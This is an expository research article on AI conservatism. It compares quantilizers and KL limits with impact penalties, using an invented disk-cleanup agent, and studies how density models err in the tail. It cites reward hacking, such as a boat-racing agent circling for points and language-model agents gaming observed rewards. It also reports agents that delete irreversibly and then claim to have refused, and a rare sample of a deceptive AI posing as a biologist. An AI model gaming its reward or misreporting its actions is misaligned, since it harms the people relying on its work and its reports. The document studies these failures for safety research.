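# Density estimates for rare actions and counterfactual world models as weak points of AI conservatism

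## Two kinds of caution and what each has to estimate

In AI safety research, conservatism means designing an AI system to avoid drastic or unfamiliar behavior even when its objective favors that behavior. Most proposals belong to one of two families. The first limits how improbable an agent's actions may be under some trusted way of acting, usually human behavior, so it requires estimating the probability of rare actions. The second penalizes the agent for how much its actions change the world, so it requires predicting what would happen with and without an action. In practice, both estimates come from learned models, which make mistakes, and it is an open question which kind of mistake does less damage. The question matters most in situations unlike those the models were trained on, and for agents that predict the world better than their overseers (the people or weaker trusted models that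 check them).

### Why an imperfect objective needs a further limit

A maximizing agent takes whichever option scores highest. The score is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, so the top-scoring option can be a strange one. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling a small patch of water to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that the usual worry is of this kind, where a goal omits part of what people intended and harm follows as a by-product. They count an agent as harmful if it leaves the world worse off than if nobody had deployed it, so an agent can fall well short of optimal and still be helpful.

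Stronger optimization tends to widen the gap between proxy and goal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes one mechanism, called extremal Goodhart after the economist Charles Goodhart. Proxy and goal agree across ordinary options, but a hard enough search reaches unusual options where they no longer do. This problem may not show up under weak optimization. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists limits on drift from a trusted reference distribution among the central remedies.

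Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, measured the gap between the reward an agent observes and a hidden reward for what the designers wanted. They used text versions of small grid puzzles from 2017. In a puzzle with a shortcut through a hazardous region, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden one. The gap grew when they trained smaller models directly on the observed reward. Ambiguity may explain part of the gap, because the prompts withheld the objective. In a boat-race puzzle, telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96. A sibling model with longer reasoning reached 48.42 without that instruction. These results come from toy grids and models that are no longer at the frontier, so they are weak evidence of the problem's size elsewhere, but the direction of the gap fits the theory.

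Turner (2022) explains in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* why designers can't rely only on correcting an objective after watching it fail. A new instruction is enough for a factory robot that goes to the wrong place, but it won't repair expensive equipment the robot has broken. Conservatism is mainly meant to prevent mistakes that cause this kind of damage.

### A maintenance agent with a full disk

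Suppose a company tells a language-model agent to free disk space on a server and scores it by gigabytes freed. The agent works through shell commands, which the operating system executes at once and which often cannot be undone. *RLVP* (2026) describes a benchmark of real shell commands in which wholesale file deletion is a shortcut that an agent trained only on final outcomes would exploit. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that 17 frontier models do not reliably recognize when to hold back, and that some agents take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused.

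The agent has four main options.

- Option A deletes temporary files, which administrators do all the time and which harms nothing.
- Option B recompresses old archives with an unusual method. Almost nobody does this, and it loses no data.
- Option C deletes a large directory that looks abandoned. Another service depends on it.
- Option D deletes logs older than thirty days, a routine command everywhere. On this particular machine the billing program has yet to read them.

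The figures below are invented, but they make the definitions easier to check.

| Option | Chance that an administrator would choose it | Space freed | Services broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: temporary files | 60% | 5 GB | 0 |
| B: unusual compression | 0.01% | 40 GB | 0 |
| C: shared directory | 0.01% | 200 GB | 1 |
| D: old logs | 30% | 8 GB | 1 |

Harmless actions that free about 1 GB each, such as emptying the trash, make up the remaining 9.98%. An agent that only maximizes the gigabytes freed picks C.

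### Limiting how improbable an action may be

The base policy is the trusted way of acting that designers keep the agent close to, and β(a | s) is the probability that it picks action a in situation s. In the example, the table's second column gives β, the chance that an administrator would choose each option. A likelihood limit is any rule that restricts or penalizes actions for being improbable under β. The simplest version sets a threshold ε and allows an action only if β(a | s) ≥ ε. The actions below the threshold, {a : β(a | s) < ε}, form the tail of the distribution, which contains the actions the base policy almost never takes.

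If ε is one in a thousand and the agent has the exact probabilities, it may choose A or D but not B or C. This ideal likelihood limit is right about A and C. It wrongly blocks B, which has the same probability as C, and wrongly allows D, because D is exactly what a competent person would have done without knowing about the billing program. Better probability estimates would fix neither error, since the agent's probabilities are already exact.

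A quantilizer applies the idea more softly. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. Instead of the single best action, a quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the actions that its base policy would produce. Its probability of taking any action, Q(a | s), therefore satisfies

Q(a | s) ≤ β(a | s) / q.

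No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. The same factor limits expected harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) puts a quantilizer's expected harm at no more than 10 times that of the base policy for q = 0.1, and no more than 100 times for q = 0.01. With q = 0.1, the maintenance agent picks C with probability 0.1%, B with 0.1%, and D with 99.8%. It breaks a service almost every time, while administrators break one about 30% of the time. That is an increase by a factor of 3.3, so the bound of 10 allows it. LessWrong's reference entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

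Training methods for language models more often use the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For an agent's policy π and base policy β it is

KL(π ‖ β) = Σₐ π(a | s) · ln [π(a | s) / β(a | s)],

which is large when π favors what β calls nearly impossible. An agent that always chose A would score about 0.5 on this measure, and one that always chose C about 9.2. Designers subtract a multiple of this number from the reward, or cap it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the reward after training strays further from the ideal as the proxy's error grows and as the KL penalty shrinks. The measure has one attractive property, which *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) points out: an outcome with zero probability under the base policy keeps zero probability under any policy at a finite KL divergence from it. Rare outcomes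 get weaker protection than impossible ones. KL is an average over the agent's choices, so a cap of 2 would still let the maintenance agent choose C about 28% of the time.

All three rules take β as given, and nobody has β. As Carey notes, a learner has samples of what people did and lacks the distribution that produced them. A density model fills the gap. It is a learned model that assigns probabilities, or densities for continuous quantities, to actions, texts or observations. Write its estimate as β̂(a | s). For a shell command, a language model computes it piece by piece, as the product of the probability of each fragment of text given the situation and the fragments before it:

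β̂(a | s) = Πᵢ β̂(aᵢ | s, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁).

In a real system, a likelihood limit applies to the estimate β̂, which must be accurate in the tail, where there are the fewest examples to learn from.

### Charging for changes to the world

An impact penalty is a cost for how much an action changes the world, or the agent's own abilities, relative to a baseline, the comparison state. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the common form as

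R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, b).

Here R_spec is the reward the designer specified for the task, b is the baseline, d measures how far the actual state sₜ deviates from the baseline, and λ sets how heavily each unit of deviation is penalized. A typical baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, though inaction is a poor standard of safety for an agent driving a car.

Designers also have to choose the deviation measure d. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, bases it on what the agent could still achieve. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, and Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do on goal i after taking action a in state s. The deviation is Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|, where a₀ is the baseline action. The hope is that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals also preserves its ability to pursue the right one. *Calibrating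 Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses the same form for language-model agents but replaces the Qᵢ with scores from several overseers.

For the full disk, let d be the number of services that stop working compared with doing nothing, and let λ be 1,000 gigabytes per service. Option A then scores 5, B scores 40, C scores 200 − 1,000 = −800, and D scores 8 − 1,000 = −992. The agent chooses B, and the penalty treats all four options correctly. This result depends on correct predictions about the shared directory and the unread logs, and on a deviation measure that counts the right thing, which the example assumes. Lindner and colleagues stress that real measures often count neutral and even welcome changes as impact.

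Those predictions come from a world model, P̂(s′ | s, a), which estimates the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. No such model is complete because, as Demski and Garrabrant observe, an agent inside the world is smaller than the world and cannot hold an accurate, detailed copy of it. Some questions also can't be answered with these probabilities alone. Suppose the agent deletes the logs and billing fails, but the billing program sometimes fails by itself anyway. Whether billing would have failed this month if the agent had kept the logs is an individual counterfactual, a question about what would have happened under another action with every hidden chance factor held as it actually was.

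The two families also limit optimization differently. An impact penalty is a kind of absolute limit, which restrains how far the agent pushes its objective, measured by either a good-enough score or the amount of change to the world. A quantilizer sets a relative limit, defined as a fraction of what the base policy already does. Because this relative limit does not use a scale for harm, the quantilizer follows the base policy into option D. An absolute limit needs such a scale and the predictions to apply it.

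There is no principled way to set either kind of limit. True performance might collapse once q drops below 0.3 on one server and hold steady down to 0.05 on another, and designers who cannot write down their true objective cannot plot how performance varies with q on either server. Demski and Garrabrant compare the quantilizer's risk level to a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, until a possibly sudden failure, and the weight λ behaves similarly.

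### What it means to degrade gracefully

Both ideal limits used exact knowledge. When learned models replace that knowledge, the main concern becomes distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it encounters in use, or P_train(s, a) ≠ P_use(s, a). Either a new server or the agent itself can cause this shift. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimization moves a policy away from the data used to train its reward model, so good predictions on that data no longer guarantee good behavior. The same reasoning applies to a density model or world model that an agent optimizes against.

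The question is whether a likelihood limit with a faulty density model or an impact penalty with a faulty world model degrades more gracefully under such a shift, and whether the answer changes once the agent predicts better than its overseers. "Gracefully" has three separate meanings here.

As the estimate gets worse, the protection weakens at a rate that depends on the rule as well as the model. Under the one-in-a-thousand threshold, the protection against C stays intact until the density model overstates C's probability tenfold, and then it disappears. A quantilizer using the same model loses protection in proportion to the error, so a tenfold overstatement raises its chance of picking C from 0.1% to about 1%. For the impact penalty, let r be the world model's probability that deleting the directory breaks a service. Option C then scores 200 − 1,000r on average, and the agent prefers B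 as long as r stays above 0.16. The penalty can therefore still protect the directory when the model badly underestimates the risk. If the model misses the dependency altogether, r is near zero and the agent deletes the directory.

Errors in either kind of model can make the agent too cautious or not cautious enough. A density model that rates A too low makes the agent refuse a harmless job, and one that rates C too high lets it do harm. A world model can cause the same two mistakes by including a dependency that does not exist or missing one that does. Refusing is usually the less serious mistake, because a person can step in and do the job. It can still do damage, since a disk that fills up can stop the server too, and *AgentAbstain* treats the choice between acting and holding back as a trade-off with errors on both sides. Designers can make the agent err toward refusing through pessimism,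 which means acting on the most cautious estimate among all models that are plausible given the data.

Finally, the two kinds of estimate differ in how easily someone can notice an error, preferably before the command runs. An estimate of 0.01% for option C is hard to check because ten thousand past clean-ups would contain only about one such case. The prediction that no service uses the directory is easier to check because an administrator can look up which programs have files open there. That check may miss a program that reads the directory once a month, and it requires an overseer who understands the prediction well enough to know what to look up.

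## What a likelihood limit needs to know about rare actions

A quantilizer's guarantee holds even if designers cannot list the harmful actions or say how bad each one is, but they need to know the base policy's probabilities, including the very small ones.

### Taylor's bound

Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the cost of action a. Designers may be unable to write this function down. We omit the situation s for brevity, so the base policy's expected cost is E_β[c] = Σₐ β(a) c(a).

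A quantilizer divides the probabilities of the actions it keeps by q, so that they sum to one, and drops the rest. That is why Q(a) never exceeds β(a)/q, and it follows that

E_Q[c] = Σₐ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σₐ [β(a)/q] c(a) = E_β[c] / q.

The proof does not use the score or depend on which actions have a high cost, so the bound holds for every nonnegative cost function, even one an adversary picks after studying the agent.

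Carey's post *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains why no other rule achieves a higher expected score under the same limit on worst-case expected harm. If a rule makes some action t times as likely as the base policy does, an adversary can place all the harm on that action, making the expected harm t times as high. Under a fixed cap on t, the highest-scoring policy raises the probability of the best actions to the cap and drops the rest, which is what a quantilizer does. If a rule sometimes takes an action that has zero probability under the base policy, its expected harm has no bound.

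The bound covers added harm but not lost benefits. Suppose administrators sometimes notice a failing disk during a clean-up and replace it. An agent that ranks actions by gigabytes freed may stop replacing failing disks. In his conference paper, Carey extends the guarantee to hidden benefits worth up to b per action, which lowers the guaranteed performance by a further b(1 − q)/q, or 99b at q = 0.01. If hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the base policy keeps a guarantee.

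The bound also covers only one decision. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. An agent that quantilizes each of ten commands separately with q = 0.1 can make a harmful sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base policy. If the agent instead treats the whole ten-command plan as one action, the factor is at most 10. But a particular ten-command plan is far less probable than any single command in it, so the agent then depends even more on probability estimates for rare actions.

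### Replacing the true base policy with a learned one

Designers could avoid estimating likelihoods by using a base policy they know exactly, such as a uniformly random choice. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a house robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. They show that quantilizing can make an agent more robust to such faults when states with high reward greatly outnumber states with corrupted reward, because a random pick among the high-reward states rarely selects the shower. This works poorly for shell commands. Nearly every random string of characters is junk, so q would have to be extremely small before the agent did anything useful. A model therefore has to learn a useful base policy from people.

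An agent with a learned model β̂ builds its quantilizer from β̂. The proof still works, but with β̂ in place of β:

E_Q[c] ≤ E_β̂[c] / q.

This limits the agent's harm relative to the harm the model would do if it acted alone. To limit it relative to the harm that people do, let R be the largest value of β̂(a)/β(a) over all actions. Then E_Q[c] ≤ (R/q) · E_β[c]. R is infinite if the model gives any probability to an action that people never take. Language models normally do this, because their standard output function gives every possible fragment of text a probability above zero.

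We can see the size of the effect by changing two assumptions in the example of the server with the full disk. Old logs are now safe to delete, so option C, deleting the shared directory, is the only harmful choice. C is also much rarer than before. Administrators delete the directory once in a billion clean-ups, and the model estimates the chance at one in a hundred thousand.

| | With the true base policy | With the learned one |
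| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of C | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Most that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can choose C | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ |
| KL divergence from choosing C half the time | 9.7 nats | 5.1 nats |
| Does a cap of 6 nats allow that? | No | Yes |

Since C frees the most space, the quantilizer chooses it as often as the limit allows. At a thousand clean-ups a day, it would delete the directory about once in 27 years using the true probabilities, and about once a day using the learned ones. Raising q can't fix this, because even at q = 1, where the agent imitates the model, it picks C with probability 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the intended limit.

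The KL figures come from the cheapest way to choose C with probability p, which is to follow the base policy the rest of the time:

KL = p ln[p/β(C)] + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − β(C))].

When the agent chooses C half the time, the model's error lowers the computed KL divergence from well above the cap to below it. Under a cap of six nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the agent can choose C about 32% of the time with exact probabilities and about 58% of the time with the learned ones. The error affects this limit less than it affects the quantilizer, because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability.

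*Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* places both methods in one family of distance measures, indexed by a number α. At α = 1, the measure is the KL divergence. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio between the agent's probability for an action and the base policy's, and the best policy under that penalty is a quantilizer. At any finite α, the agent may raise a single action's probability far above its base probability. Under a KL penalty of weight γ, the best policy given in the post is proportional to β(a) · exp[score(a)/γ]. Overstating C's base probability by a factor of 10,000 therefore has the same effect as adding 9.2γ to its score.

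A simpler design picks the action with the highest value of score(a) + λ ln β(a). Carey warns that such an agent always takes the same action, with no bound on the harm it can do. With λ = 12 and exact probabilities, option C (deleting the shared directory) gets about −49 and deleting temporary files gets about −1, so the agent deletes temporary files. With the learned probability, C gets about 62, so the agent deletes the shared directory every time.

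### Why overestimates and underestimates do different damage

Suppose the model instead underestimates a harmless option, putting the unusual compression method, option B, at 10⁻⁸ when administrators actually use it once in ten thousand clean-ups. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 then chooses B almost never instead of 1% of the time, which reduces the space saved by about 0.3 gigabytes per clean-up on average. Overestimating C breaks a service once in a thousand clean-ups. Both estimates are off by a factor of ten thousand, but the loss from underestimating B can never exceed the benefit of B, while the loss from overestimating C is as large as the harm C does.

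Underestimates can still make the method useless. The Rényi post describes a person and an AI system that can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but by different methods. When the system tries to imitate the person, the base policy it learns rarely solves the puzzle. A quantilizer built on that policy is unlikely to solve it either unless its designers loosen the limit a great deal, and a loose limit also allows harmful actions.

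Ordinary training does little to prevent the dangerous error. Designers usually train a density model to minimize its average log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what people actually did. If the model gives 10⁻⁸ to something an administrator then does, its loss on that example is about 18 nats. Giving a probability of 10⁻⁵ to an action nobody takes slightly lowers the probabilities of everything else, which adds only about 0.00001 nats per decision. A model can therefore have nearly perfect average loss and still overstate C's probability by a factor of ten thousand.

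Some harmful commands also look ordinary. MIRI discusses a quantilizer that might pass its job to a maximizer, because building an unrestricted optimizer is an effective way to get a high score. The quantilizer avoids this if such delegation is very unlikely under its base policy. But server administrators routinely download and run other people's clean-up scripts. A density model would have to assign a low probability to the rare script that optimizes without limits and a normal probability to the thousands that look much like it.

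### How many observations a rare action needs

Suppose designers want to show from logs, with 95% confidence, that administrators choose C no more than once in a billion decisions. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no case in n independent decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 0.05 when n ≈ 3/p, so at p = 10⁻⁹ the designers would need about 3 billion decisions without a case. A thousand administrators who each made a hundred such decisions a day would take about 82 years to make that many. If the log contained one case, the designers would need about 4.7 billion decisions.

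Large errors are easier to catch. About 300,000 decisions without a case would be enough to reject the model's estimate of 10⁻⁵ in the example, and a company could plausibly collect that many. The true rate could still be anywhere from zero to 10⁻⁵.

These counts assume that all the decisions come from the same situation. No two servers are in exactly the same state, so designers have to pool decisions from servers they consider similar. If deleting the directory is normal on most servers but disastrous on one, pooled data gives the wrong answer for that server, no matter how much data there is.

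Statisticians have a standard tool for estimating the probability of things they have not yet seen. The work goes back to Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), and biologists use it to decide how many more genomes to sequence. The missing mass is the total probability of everything absent from a sample. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines it, for a sample s₁, …, sₙ from a distribution D over a set S, as

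M = D(S \ {s₁, …, sₙ}).

The Good–Turing estimator, which Good published in 1953, estimates the chance that the next item will be new by dividing the number of items that appear exactly once by the sample size, n. If a log holds a million clean-up commands and 2,000 of them appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next command is not already in the log is 0.2%.

That 0.2% covers all unseen commands, including harmless oddities, typing errors and C, and the estimator can't divide it among them. A density model has to do this by generalizing from similar commands it has seen, and that generalization could produce the ten-thousandfold error.

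Even the total probability of unseen actions is hard to estimate precisely enough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) finds that the worst-case mean squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.617/n for the Good–Turing estimator, and at least 1/(4n) for any estimator. With 3 billion observations, the typical error in the worst case is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ for Good–Turing and at least 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ for any alternative. Both are around ten thousand times larger than the rate in question. Many distributions are easier than the worst case, but designers would need a reason to think theirs was one of them.

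*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) addresses relative error, which matters more to a quantilizer than absolute error because the quantilizer's bound weakens with the ratio between the learned and the true probability. The paper proves that no method can learn the missing mass to a given relative accuracy for every possible distribution. Success requires assumptions about the distribution's structure, typically that it has a heavy tail, with many rare items that together carry substantial probability. Shell commands may well satisfy this, since people type many one-off commands. The assumption would help estimate the total missing mass but would not reveal C's share of it.

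A model could avoid overestimating unseen actions by giving them all zero probability. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cautions against treating unseen items this way, which is sound advice for prediction because new things do happen. A likelihood limit that used these zeros would be safe from C, but it would also block every harmless new command, including most commands that contain a file name nobody has used before.

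### Sampling actions and scoring them

The threshold rule, the KL penalty and the weighted sum all score proposed actions, so they need a number for β̂(a). A quantilizer only needs actions sampled from the base policy. It can approximate q = 0.01 by drawing 100 actions from the model and choosing the one with the best score.

Sampling still has the error, because the samples come from the same learned distribution. If each draw is C with probability 10⁻⁵, the chance that C appears among 100 draws is about 10⁻³, the same limit as before. The advantage of sampling is that the agent only considers actions the model produces. With a scoring rule, an optimizer can propose any action, so it can search for those whose probability the model overstates.

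Samples can also come from people instead of a model. If a company asks 100 administrators to each propose a command and the agent picks the best-scoring proposal, the chance of C is at most 100 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁷. Although this requires 100 administrators for every clean-up, it recovers Taylor's original bound without estimating any probabilities, provided that the administrators behave as they normally would.

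An easier option is to test the learned policy. Designers can draw a million commands from the model, run them on copies of the server and count the broken services. An action with probability 10⁻⁵ would turn up about ten times. This test measures E_β̂[c], which the guarantee for a learned base policy depends on, so that guarantee is still useful. But the test has the same sampling limit as the logs, and its results apply only to the servers that designers copied and the failures that their checks can detect.

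Carey tested quantilizers that learned from samples in three simple games, using 901 human plays of a car-and-hill game, 3,835 of a hopping robot game and 380 of video pinball. He ranked the plays by a flawed proxy score and trained neural networks to imitate the top fraction. In all three games, the quantilizers did better on the true objective than agents that maximized the proxy, which scored high on the proxy but did badly on the true objective. A quantilizer trained on the top 1% of plays (q = 0.01) clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, even though that top 1% was only about 38 plays and the network had to generalize from very little. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game to which the theoretical guarantee applied. These experiments, with five training runs per method, show that quantilizing can work with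 learned policies, but they can't show whether it controls one-in-a-billion actions.

### What quantilizing adds to a generative model

A language model trained on human text is already a learned base policy, and Jermyn (2022) argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that quantilizing adds little to it. His construction prompts the model to describe how a good person would carry out a task, samples 1/q answers and returns the best one. With a single sample, the answer is about as safe and capable as the person the model imitates. Taking more samples makes the returned answer more powerful but also moves it further from what people ordinarily do.

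The gain is small for the computing power it takes. Choosing the best of 1/q samples provides about log₂(1/q) bits of selection, so 100 samples give 6.6 bits and a million give 20. Jermyn expects that training a larger model for longer would be a better use of the same computing power. He also worries that a model asked for an excellent biologist's plan might, in rare samples, produce the plan of a deceptive AI system posing as an excellent biologist. People never wrote such text as a biologist's plan, but the model may still give it some probability.

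A commenter under the post objects that quantilizers were never meant to make generative models safer, only to be safer than systems that optimize freely, on tasks where the training distribution is safe and a little filtering is enough. They consider unsafe training data a bigger problem than the statistical trade-off, and suggest training a second model on the filtered answers to save compute. The commenter seems right about the purpose but assumes that the learned distribution is safe in its tail, which designers can't easily verify. A second model would also need its own density estimates, which would have new errors.

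Another commenter proposes training the model on its own outputs so that its simulation of a fairly good biologist gradually improves. Jermyn answers that gradual changes could still lead from an average person to a dangerous system. Taylor's bound would help little, because after several rounds the base policy would describe behavior that no person had ever shown.

Prompts weaken the guarantee as well. If the base policy is the model's overall distribution of text, a prompt can make an answer up to 1/P(prompt) times as likely, because the probability of an answer given a prompt is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the prompt. Carey (2021) concludes in *RyanCarey's Shortform* that text generators such as GPT-3 act as quantilizers with a very low q, equal to the chance that a person would write the prompt. If that chance is one in a million, the bound allows a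 millionfold increase in expected harm even before the designers select among answers.

### What the spread of the base policy means

So far, β(C) = 10⁻⁹ has meant that administrators choose C once in a billion clean-ups. The meaning of a probability is less clear for one administrator at one moment. A very good predictor, given the person, the server and the time of day, might predict the next command with near certainty. If it assigned 99.9999% probability to deleting temporary files, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose that command at least 99.99% of the time. The quantilizer would in practice imitate the person, with almost no room to do better.

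A weaker predictor spreads probability over more actions, which gives the quantilizer more options, but part of that spread reflects the predictor's uncertainty about what people do. Suppose a model assigns 99.999% probability to the hypothesis that administrators at a company never delete the shared directory, and 0.001% to the hypothesis that they delete it routinely. Its probability for C, deleting the directory, is then 10⁻⁵. This number may be a reasonable summary of the model's uncertainty, but the quantilizer uses it as the rate at which administrators delete the directory, which it is not. Training on more data would reduce this uncertainty, but it would also remove some of the options that made the quantilizer useful.

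People could deliberately act at random to spread probability across more actions, but it is unclear how they should do this without making worse decisions. Designers could instead define the base policy as the behavior of a randomly chosen member of a group, such as a group of administrators. Differences between people would then keep probability spread across actions even if the model predicted each person perfectly.

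Another possibility is to vary the circumstances of a single person's decision. People often don't choose a plan because they haven't thought of it, rather than because they rejected it. Designers could ask a good predictor what the person would do if the options appeared in another order, if the room were slightly warmer, or if some random word had just come to mind. The base policy is the distribution of actions across these variations. Some variations make decisions worse, as when a change in temperature affects whether someone wears a jacket, so designers would have to choose different ones for different tasks. This approach gives the tail a clear meaning even with an excellent predictor, but it also makes the tail harder to check, because logs record only what people did in the circumstances they actually faced.

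Designers could define a quantilizer's base policy by giving each action a probability that falls as its impact penalty rises, so that drastic actions are improbable. The quantilizer would then need no density model of human behavior, but it would need a world model to predict what each action changes.

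## How far learned probabilities are wrong in the tail

Nobody knows the true probabilities of human actions, so researchers have instead tested density models on sources whose probabilities they can calculate.

### A language with known probabilities

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, trained a GPT-2-medium model from scratch on 1.5 million sentences of web text and treated its output as a language of its own. They could compute the exact probability of any sentence in this artificial language. They then trained new models on a million generated sentences and tested them on 500,000 fresh ones. The error on a sentence x is

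error(x) = ln p_M(x) − ln p_L(x),

where p_L is the true probability and p_M is the new model's estimate. A negative error is an underestimate.

Nearly every sentence in this test is in the tail. "So what's going to happen?" has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and a thirteen-word sentence about fisheries has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸.

The new models, which included GPT-2 models and an LSTM (an older type of network), underestimated the probability of most test sentences, and the underestimate was larger for rarer sentences. GPT-2-medium did slightly better than GPT-2-small, but the difference was mostly within the margin of error. Rare sentences tend to be long, so small errors have more chances to add up, but the errors on long sentences were larger than this would explain.

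The paper plots the errors without listing their values, but its perplexity figures give a rough minimum. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token (a word or piece of a word). A GPT-2-medium trained only on the million sentences had a perplexity of 25.4 on new text from the artificial language. A copy first trained on ordinary web text reached 20.9. The first model's average error must therefore be at least ln(25.4/20.9) ≈ 0.2 nats per token. Over a 20-token sentence, that is about 4 nats, so the model typically underestimates the probability of such a sentence by a factor of 50 or more. These estimates are approximate because the paper averages perplexity over sentences.

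Any imperfect model underestimates on average in a test like this, because the average error over sentences drawn from the language equals −KL(p_L ‖ p_M), which is never positive. It is more informative that the error grows with rarity and that more data doesn't remove it. When LeBrun and colleagues trained models on 30 million sentences, the error shrank at first and then leveled off. Models pretrained on web text showed the same pattern. On sentences the model had trained on, the error almost vanished after about five passes through the data, for rare and common sentences alike, so the problem is in generalizing to new sentences.

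Because probabilities sum to one, a model that underestimates the probability of real sentences must overestimate that of other sequences. To find out which ones, LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 successive edits to each test sentence, each time swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing a token, which produced 15 million sequences. As the edits accumulated, the model's underestimates shrank and then became overestimates. The model also overestimated most random strings of tokens. They conclude that language models tend to spread probability too evenly over possible sequences.

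The errors were worse in artificial languages with less randomness. That may be a problem for likelihood limits, since an administrator doing a routine job usually picks from a few standard commands, but the experiment did not test actions. The GPT-2 models also had an easier task in one respect than learning from people, because they had the same architecture as the generator they were learning from. LeBrun and colleagues caution that real language probably has more structure than their artificial languages, which could change the results.

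### What these errors do to a likelihood limit

The underestimates make an agent too cautious. Suppose administrators choose some harmless command 2% of the time and the model underestimates that probability by a factor of 50. The model's estimate is then 0.04%, so a threshold of 0.1% blocks the command.

The overestimates are the more dangerous error because some of the misplaced probability may go to shell commands that run and do damage. Much of it is harmless, since most garbled commands just return an error message.

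Designers can't fix both errors by moving the threshold. Lowering it a hundredfold, to 10⁻⁵, would allow more harmless but unusual commands. It would also allow option C from the earlier example, deleting the shared directory, because the learned model gave C a probability of 10⁻⁵.

LeBrun and colleagues did not specifically test sequences like C, which are well formed but which the source almost never produces. Such sequences rarely appear in a random sample, and random damage rarely creates them. A model that gives too little probability to typical behavior must give too much to other behavior, so it could plausibly overestimate the probability of C, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

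### Unfamiliar images that look more likely than familiar ones

A density model can rate a whole category of unfamiliar data as more likely than the data it learned from. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea of training a density model alongside a classifier and refusing to classify any input with a low density. This idea dates back to at least 1994 and is a likelihood limit applied to inputs instead of actions.

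Glow, a model that computes exact densities, was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. The table shows the average bits per dimension, where lower means a higher density.

| Images given to the model trained on CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension |
| --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 training images | 3.386 |
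| New CIFAR-10 images | 3.464 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| Images of a single constant color | 0.589 |

Each image contains 3,072 numbers, so a difference of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore gave a typical image of a house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical new image of the kind it had trained on. A filter that rejected low-density images would reject the familiar kind before the house numbers.

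PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders showed the same effect. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference, and stopping the training earlier would not have helped either. The effect did not occur when the datasets were swapped. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain much of this by how much the pixels vary. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so they sit closer to the middle of the distribution, where the density is high. We can see this with a simple bell-shaped density in D dimensions. If the training data have variance σ² in every dimension and the new data have the same mean but a smaller variance τ², the new data's average log density is higher by

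D(σ² − τ²) / (2σ²).

Halving the variance in 3,072 dimensions raises the log density by 768 nats. Making images grayer raised their likelihood under Glow, as this explanation predicts.

Similarly, a model of an agent's actions could assign a high probability to a bland or repetitive plan that nobody would carry out. Nalisnick and colleagues note that other scoring methods and changes to training, including training on examples of outliers, can help models detect unfamiliar inputs. But designers who use known outliers have to guess what kinds of unfamiliar input the model will receive.

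### Why a perfect density can still mislead

A natural response is to build a better density model. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect one would not identify anomalies, because density depends on how the data are encoded. If f is a reversible change of encoding, the new density is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det f′(x)|,

where |det f′(x)| measures how much f stretches the space around x. Stretching lowers the density and squeezing raises it, although nothing about the underlying events has changed.

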